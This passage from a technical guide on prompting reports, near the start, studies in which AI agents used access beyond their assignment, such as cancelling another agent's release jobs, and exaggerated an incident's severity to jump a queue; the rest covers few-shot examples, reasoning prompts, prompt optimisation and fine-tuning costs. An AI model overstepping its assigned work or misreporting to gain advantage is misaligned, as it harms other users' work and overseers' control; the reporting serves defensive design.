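A prompt changes how likely an action is, but it can't make the action impossible. Ji and colleagues therefore recommend a last line of defence in the operating system that blocks dangerous commands or requires confirmation from outside the agent. This would work even if the model misread the request and the harness missed the mistake.

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, tested limits of this kind on pairs of agents that shared a system. Each agent had a written record of the work assigned to it, but the software let it interfere with the other agent's work. In one setting, an agent could cancel the other's jobs in a queue for releasing software.

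When the prompt didn't list the interfering action as an option, no agent took it in any of the 12 conditions (52 runs each), although the tool was always available. When the prompt listed the action and stated what the agent would gain, and the agent's reward depended on beating the other agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. A list of options can influence an agent much as an instruction does, so developers should leave out actions that the task doesn't need.

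Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, didn't interfere in any of their 100 runs. The reasons they gave were mostly about harm and fairness. Only about 28% of their refusals mentioned whose work it was, so the models might still overstep when an action looks harmless.

Kanchi then added two defences in a second setting, where agents handled security incidents. One was a simple program that blocked any action on work not assigned to the agent. The other was a smaller model that checked each action before it took effect. Both stopped all interference. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.5's interference led the other agent to miss its deadline in 15 of 40 runs. Missed deadlines fell to zero with the program and to one with the checking model.

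The remaining miss shows that limiting what an agent may act on doesn't prevent misuse within those limits. An agent could exaggerate the severity of its own incident to move ahead in the queue, and neither defence prevented this because the agent was acting on its own work.

Ordinary permissions are also too coarse to express what a user wants. Kanchi points out that organisations grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while assignments can change every hour. The program in this test worked so well partly because it had an exact record of each agent's responsibilities, which most users never write.

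Some requests would be hard to turn into such a record. In one AuthorizationBench task, a user asks an agent to send their performance dates to a booking agent. In one run, the agent also included the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer thought these details went beyond the request, while the model that scored the runs classed them as useful context. A permission to send email could not settle whether the agent should have included them.

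Emily's request is easier because an agent that only suggests which emails to delete doesn't need permission to delete them. With read-only access, it could have misread her instruction without deleting anything. If a task does need a risky permission, the developer can set the software to require confirmation for irreversible actions, and use the prompt to name the target and say when the agent should ask.

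## Choosing between instructions, examples and fine-tuning

GPT-3 usually did better with examples in its prompt than without them, so adding examples became a standard way to improve a prompt. Daya Guo, Dejian Yang and colleagues (2025) advised against adding examples for DeepSeek-R1, their model trained to reason at length before it answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, they wrote that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and recommended describing the problem and the output format instead, but they gave no figures with this advice.

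### When examples still help

In later tests of R1, adding examples lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. *Absurd World* (2026) tests reasoning about deliberately absurd versions of real situations. A later version of R1 got everything right without examples, but only 88% to 98% with them, depending on the rules. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1's accuracy at choosing one of five ratings for Amazon reviews rose from 76.77% with no examples to 91.29% with 30.

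The difference is probably because a reasoning puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, while a rating scale depends on a convention. Examples can show where a particular set of reviewers drew the line between four stars and five, which a model can't work out by reasoning.

In *TextReasoningBench*, Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared prompts containing no examples with prompts containing four examples on five classification tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models answered directly.

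| Task | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5.2, four | Qwen3-8B, none | Qwen3-8B, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 87.8 | 88.6 | 78.5 | 86.0 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 93.0 | 93.6 | 80.2 | 77.2 |
| Sentiment of a film review | 94.5 | 96.0 | 92.1 | 93.8 |
| Irony in tweets | 85.4 | 86.7 | 49.1 | 61.7 |
| Sarcasm in tweets | 82.8 | 83.9 | 32.1 | 43.9 |

Examples helped the stronger model on every task, but only slightly. The gain of 0.6 points on the second task amounts to three questions out of 500. The smaller model gained far more on irony and sarcasm, where it had started below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that scores below chance probably classifies sarcasm by different criteria from the people who labelled the tweets, and examples can correct that.

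Examples can also make performance much worse. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 score of 0.907 on a classification task without examples, 0.635 with two and about 0.78 with five or eight. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.) According to the paper, the examples led the model to write longer answers that buried the right label in irrelevant material. A developer who sees such a drop should read some of the answers before concluding that the model misunderstood the task.

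### From "Let's think step by step" to reasoning training

In 2022, researchers found that language models solved more problems if the examples in the prompt included written working as well as answers, a technique they called *chain-of-thought prompting*. Later that year, Kojima and colleagues showed that adding "Let's think step by step" was enough to make a model write out its reasoning without examples. Writing out the reasoning helps because everything the model writes becomes part of the text it predicts from. It can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step, instead of producing the answer at once.

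Developers have since trained models to do this without the phrase. During one stage of R1's training, the model wrote 16 attempts at each question. For mathematics, code and logic, fixed rules scored the attempts, and the training algorithm made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

It is hard to measure whether the phrase still adds anything, because many models reason even when told not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested 29 open models with up to 35 billion weights in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. When the prompt asked for the final answer alone, the models still wrote long answers to 43% of questions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and most of those answers contained reasoning.

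The researchers therefore also forced direct answers by writing the start of each answer for the model and stopping it after 16 more tokens. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that they ran with its reasoning mode off, "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy on competition mathematics by 2.7 points compared with asking for a direct answer, and by 16.0 points compared with forcing one. Reasoning still helped, but the model was already doing most of it even when asked for a direct answer. The current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off, so the phrase is of little use with them.

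Ariel and colleagues also found one way examples can do harm. They put five solved GSM8K problems in the prompt, showing only the questions and final answers. Average accuracy fell by 5.67 points when the models could answer at any length, but rose by 2.87 points when the researchers forced direct answers. The examples contained useful information, but the models also copied their brevity. The share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, so the models lost more from not reasoning than they gained from the examples.

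Examples with written working avoid this problem but can impose an unsuitable style. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, using three small models from 2024 on GSM8K. The table gives each model's accuracy and, for prompts with examples, shows the best result from 1 to 16 examples.

| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Solutions written by people | The model's own solutions |
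|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, lost almost ten points when the examples in its prompt were solutions written by people. It lost nothing when the examples were its own correct solutions to other problems, so the harm came mainly from the style of the human solutions. Llama often wrote an answer before justifying it, so any prompt that made it reason first helped.

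Scores also depend on how the answer is extracted. With one human-written example, Qwen scored 3.0% when the software looked for an answer in the dataset's format and 86.9% when a further prompt asked the model to state its final answer.

Selecting better examples doesn't seem to help strong models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tried several ways of choosing eight worked examples for each problem and found that the results mostly matched or fell below those without examples. It concludes that the examples mainly get the model to answer in the expected format. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) warns that examples can limit how long a model reasons on harder problems, so it tests base models on those problems without examples.

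For mathematics and similar problems, a current model usually needs only the problem and a description of the output format. For classification, reasoning may not be worth the extra tokens. On the five tasks in the first table, asking GPT-5.2 to think step by step roughly doubled the number of tokens, while its average score went from 0.873 to 0.871. Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning didn't consistently make examples more useful when they tested vision-language models on pictures that contradict what is normally true.

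### Hundreds of examples, or five well-chosen ones

Long context windows allow a prompt to hold hundreds or thousands of examples. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) studied such prompts systematically. In one task, the model reads a string of 20 ones and zeros and states after each digit whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle et al., 2025) repeated the test with Gemini 1.5 Pro. With 100 examples, the model got the whole sequence right about 20% of the time, and it improved with more examples.

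The benefit of adding examples depends on the task. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024) found that with more examples, Gemini kept improving on tasks that depend on knowledge, such as working out dates, but didn't improve on those that depend on reasoning, such as tracking objects as people swap them.

More examples can also make results worse. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered 76% of science questions correctly with 256 examples and 73% with 512. With 1,024, it ran out of memory. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) notes that Agarwal and colleagues also found that the largest number of examples isn't always best. Most of these models are small or old, and the best number for a current model could be much higher.

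A developer can have software pick the most relevant labelled cases for each query instead of putting every case in the prompt. The usual method converts the query and every case into vectors that represent their meaning, then selects the cases whose vectors are closest to the query's. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, compared this method with fixed lists of 100 to 300 examples on six tasks. The table shows average accuracy, with a column for each number of labelled cases available.

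| Method | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases in the prompt | 76.9% | 77.8% | 76.9% |
| The five most similar cases | 75.8% | 77.3% | 78.3% |
| An automatically improved instruction | 74.1% | 74.3% | 74.0% |

The original instruction alone scored 74.5%. Five selected examples did about as well as 200 fixed ones. Selection also worked better with a larger collection, presumably because it was more likely to contain an example close to the query.

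Krazius and colleagues found no significant difference between the best method and the runner-up on any task they compared. The two were often nearly the same method, so this doesn't show that examples are useless. On arithmetic, the best method selected five cases out of 300 and scored 66.0%, while the runner-up selected five out of 200 and scored 65.5%. The instruction alone scored 54.5%, or 23 fewer correct answers out of 200 than the best method.

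On questions about a passage, however, the instruction alone did best, at 90.0%. The passage already contains the answer, so examples have little to add. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is now old, and the prompts allowed only a bare answer. A model that could reason might gain less from examples on arithmetic.

Examples chosen for their similarity to the input tend to share a label, so the model may just copy that label. Mishra and colleagues compared the model with a vote among the examples' labels, and their results suggested such copying. If the vote is nearly as accurate as the model, the developer may not need the model. A fixed list of examples should cover every label and include borderline cases.

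### Codebooks written for people

Many organisations already have detailed instructions, written for their staff, on how to classify text. Researchers call such a document a *codebook*. It typically explains the background, defines each category and gives a few worked examples. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) tested whether codebooks work as prompts without being rewritten for a model.

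They used three codebooks from experimental economics. The first is for deciding whether a chat message in a game about contributing to a common fund contains a promise. The other two are for rating how strategically a player is thinking, one in a voting game and the other in coordination games. On their scale, a level-0 player has no strategy, a level-1 player responds to what level-0 players would do, and so on. Language models already have a concept of a promise, but their training data is much less likely to include this scale applied to messages.

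The researchers removed material such as greetings and payment details but otherwise barely changed the wording. They scored the models only on messages that two people had labelled the same way. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy without reasoning.

| Prompt | Promises | Strategy, voting | Strategy, coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line definitions | 73.2% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| One-line definitions and examples | 89.8% | 84.8% | 70.0% |
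| Full codebook text | 74.2% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Full codebook text and examples | 88.2% | 84.0% | 81.7% |

The complete codebook gave good results on all three tasks, but for different reasons. On promises, definitions barely helped, while examples added at least 14 points, probably because the hard part was knowing where these particular annotators drew the line, as with the star ratings. On the strategy tasks, either the definitions or the examples could give the model most of what it needed, except on coordination, where the codebook had only five examples, compared with 21 for promises and 13 for voting. Instructions and examples can therefore partly replace each other, which is consistent with the calculations of how many examples an instruction is worth.

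Reasoning could not replace missing definitions. It lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on the voting task by 11.5 points with one-line definitions, and made no significant difference on any task with the full text. If the levels aren't clearly defined, reasoning can lead a model to apply a consistent but wrong scale.

Smaller models made less use of the codebooks. The paper's headline figure of 82–88% agreement with people applies only to GPT-5.4; the two small models ranged from 68% to 83%. On the voting task, the small models did best with clear definitions and little or no background.

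These results come from favourable conditions. The codebooks are unusually precise, the messages come from tightly controlled games, and the scoring left out every message that people disagreed about. Accuracy would probably be lower on everyday material with vaguer categories. Still, GPT-5.4 did about as well with the raw codebook, payment instructions included, as with the cleaned one. Someone with a good codebook can start by pasting it in, then improve the definitions rather than the formatting.

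### Searching for a better prompt automatically

Software can also improve a prompt by trial and error. The usual loop has four steps:

1. A language model proposes several instructions.
2. The software runs each one on labelled cases and scores the answers.
3. A model reads the best instructions, often with the cases they got wrong, and writes revised versions.
4. The software scores those too, and repeats the process until the scores stop rising or the budget runs out.

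APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), from 2022, showed that a language model could write candidate instructions for a task and rank them. Later methods focus more on revising prompts. GEPA, from 2025, has a model read the full record of an attempt, including its reasoning and any error messages, and describe what went wrong. GEPA also keeps prompts that do best on only some of the cases, since the lessons from two such prompts may be worth combining. According to the paper's title, this approach "can outperform reinforcement learning", which learns from a score alone and typically needs many more attempts.

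The gains depend on how much is wrong with the first prompt. Krazius and colleagues ran three rounds of a similar loop, and the resulting instructions scored slightly lower on average than the originals. But three rounds with an old model are a weak test, and the requirements-aware optimisers did improve prompts that contained long lists. Çelebi and Penczynski cite a 2026 paper which found that optimisation was no better than a coin flip on tasks that the model's default behaviour already suited.

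Optimisation also costs many model runs. Scoring 20 candidates on 50 cases takes 1,000, before any revision.

A subtler cost is that the winning prompt's score is too high. Suppose all 20 candidates have a true accuracy of 75%. On 50 cases, each score will typically be off by about $\sqrt{0.75\times0.25/50}\approx 6$ points, purely by chance. If those errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores will be about 1.9 times that far above the truth, so the best candidate will seem to be about 86% accurate. With 500 cases, it would seem to be about 79% accurate. (In practice the errors overlap, because every candidate faces the same cases, so the inflation is smaller.)

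A loop that revises prompts can make this worse by writing rules that fit particular test cases. The remedy is to keep some labelled cases out of the loop and use them once, at the end. Krazius and colleagues did this, so they could tell that the optimised prompts were no better.

### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same cases

A developer with labelled cases can put them in the prompt or use them for fine-tuning. Bornschein and colleagues compared the two on 23 difficult tasks in logic and language, along with a third method that combines them. The combined method fine-tunes the model on texts that each contain several examples followed by a new case. The fine-tuned model still gets examples in its prompt, so the prompt has the same format as the training texts. The table gives average accuracy for the three sizes of Gemma-2.

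| Labelled cases | Weights | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 billion | 37.2% | 27.3% | 55.3% |
| 30 | 9 billion | 57.1% | 52.8% | 68.7% |
| 30 | 27 billion | 64.6% | 62.6% | 72.3% |
| About 150 | 2 billion | 37.6% | 50.7% | 67.5% |
| About 150 | 9 billion | 56.6% | 69.7% | 78.7% |
| About 150 | 27 billion | 64.2% | 72.6% | 81.8% |

With 30 cases, prompting beat fine-tuning at every model size. With about 150, fine-tuning did much better than prompting, which hardly improved with the extra cases. Combining the two always beat using either alone. With 150 cases, the 9-billion-weight model using both methods outscored Gemini 1.5 Pro, a generally much more capable model, which reached 76.6% with examples in its prompt.

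The number of cases at which fine-tuning overtakes prompting depends partly on how the model is trained. When the researchers trained only a small add-on instead of all the weights, the 9-billion-weight model reached 59.1% accuracy with 30 cases, slightly better than prompting. Fine-tuning also requires more care in choosing training settings. With 150 cases, using the same settings for every task instead of choosing them for each one lowered that model's accuracy from 69.7% to 60.2%, while the combined method lost only one point.

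The comparison puts prompting at a disadvantage because the prompts contained no instructions and the models answered without reasoning. On nearly the same set of tasks, Ariel and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen4-Max's accuracy by 16.2 points over making it answer without reasoning. Fine-tuning a small model might therefore require far more than 150 cases to be worthwhile when the alternative is a current model with a good instruction and room to reason.

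Some tasks strongly favour fine-tuning. On Agarwal and colleagues' odd-or-even task, the largest Gemma-2 model got under 2% of sequences right with 300 examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on about 100 examples raised this to 100%, and the combined method needed only about 30. But for translation from Kurdish and Bemba into English, fine-tuning gave slightly worse results than prompting. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that the model already translates well into English and that further training on so few sentences disrupts this ability.

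Generalisation includes drawing new conclusions from what a model has learned, as well as accuracy on more cases of the same kind. Earlier work that Bornschein and colleagues cite found that a model fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to infer that B is A, although it easily makes this inference when the statement is in its prompt. Suppose a model learns from fine-tuning that the Harlow Prize went to Ines Duarte. It may name her when asked who won the prize, but fail to name the prize when asked what she won.

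Lampinen and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically, using invented facts that couldn't have been in the models' pretraining data. Models generally handled reversals and simple deductions better when the facts were in the prompt than when they had been fine-tuned on the same facts. The researchers reduced the gap by having a model write out such inferences and adding them to the fine-tuning data. One plausible explanation is that fine-tuning on a sentence only makes its words more likely in the order they appear, while a model with the sentence in its prompt can look back at any part of it.

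Fine-tuning suits a stable task, such as sorting messages, for which there are many labelled examples. Facts and rules that a model has to combine in new ways are usually better in the prompt, where the developer can also correct them without retraining the model.

### Training a prompt into the weights

If a long prompt already works well, a developer can train the model to behave as though the prompt were there. Askell and colleagues (2021) called this *context distillation*. One copy of the model gets the prompt $C$ and an input $x$, and its weights stay fixed. A second copy gets only $x$, and training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to make its predictions match those of the first. The quantity to reduce is:

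$$\sum_{y} p(y\mid C,x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid C,x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

Here $p$ is the copy with the prompt, $p_\theta$ is the copy without it, and $y$ ranges over the possible outputs. Suppose the copy with the prompt gives a message a 90% chance of being a complaint and the copy without it gives 60%. The sum is $0.9\log(0.9/0.6)+0.1\log(0.1/0.4)\approx 0.23$, and it falls to zero if the copy without the prompt also gives 90%.

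A developer can train one copy of a model to reproduce, without the prompt, the answers another copy gives with it. This requires typical inputs but no labelled cases, because the prompted copy supplies the answers. The second copy learns the probability the prompted copy assigns to a label, such as 90%, and not just the label, so it picks up the prompted copy's uncertainty. It also picks up its mistakes. The developer has to repeat the training whenever the prompt changes, and can no longer read the instructions to see what the model is supposed to do.

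### A worked choice

Suppose a company sorts 10,000 customer messages a day into eight categories. It has a written guide of 1,000 tokens and 300 messages that staff have already labelled. Each message or example is about 100 tokens long. Input costs $0.50 per million tokens. Opening text that is identical in every prompt costs a tenth of that, because the software can save the intermediate results. These figures are made up, and the table leaves out the small cost of writing a one-word label.

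| Method | Tokens per message | Daily cost, nothing saved | Daily cost, opening saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide only | 1,100 | $5.50 | $1.00 |
| Guide and 20 fixed examples | 3,100 | $15.50 | $2.00 |
| Guide and 5 selected examples | 1,600 | $8.00 | $3.50 |
| Fine-tuned model, no guide | 100 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

Caching the opening of the prompt reverses the cost order, making fixed examples cheaper than selected ones. The fixed examples are part of the cached opening, while the selected ones change with every message and are charged at full price. Reasoning that uses 500 tokens per message, at $3 per million output tokens, would add $15 a day, about as much as the most expensive prompt in the table costs in total.

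The company should first set aside 150 labelled messages for testing and try the guide alone. It can then add 20 examples from the other 150, chosen to cover all eight categories and borderline cases between them. If accuracy is around 85%, a score from 150 messages will typically be off by about three points, so a gain of one or two points doesn't justify the more complicated prompt. Testing a few rewordings of the guide would also show how much the score depends on its phrasing.

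Fine-tuning is worth considering if prompting falls short or costs too much. Let $F$ be the full cost of one round of fine-tuning, including new labels and tests. The number of days before it pays for itself is:

$$\frac{F}{\text{daily cost of prompting}-\text{daily cost of the fine-tuned model}}$$

If $F$ is $600, fine-tuning takes 40 days to recover its cost compared with the 20-example prompt if the prompt's opening is not saved, and 400 days if it is. A company that revises its categories every few months should therefore keep the prompt and save its opening. With each revision, it can edit the guide in minutes, but it still has to relabel the affected test messages and examples. A fine-tuned model would also need new training data.

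At a million messages a day, the saved prompt would cost $200 a day and the fine-tuned model $50, so fine-tuning would pay for itself in four days. By then the company would have far more than 300 messages to train on. It could use the prompted model to label new ones and have staff check a sample.
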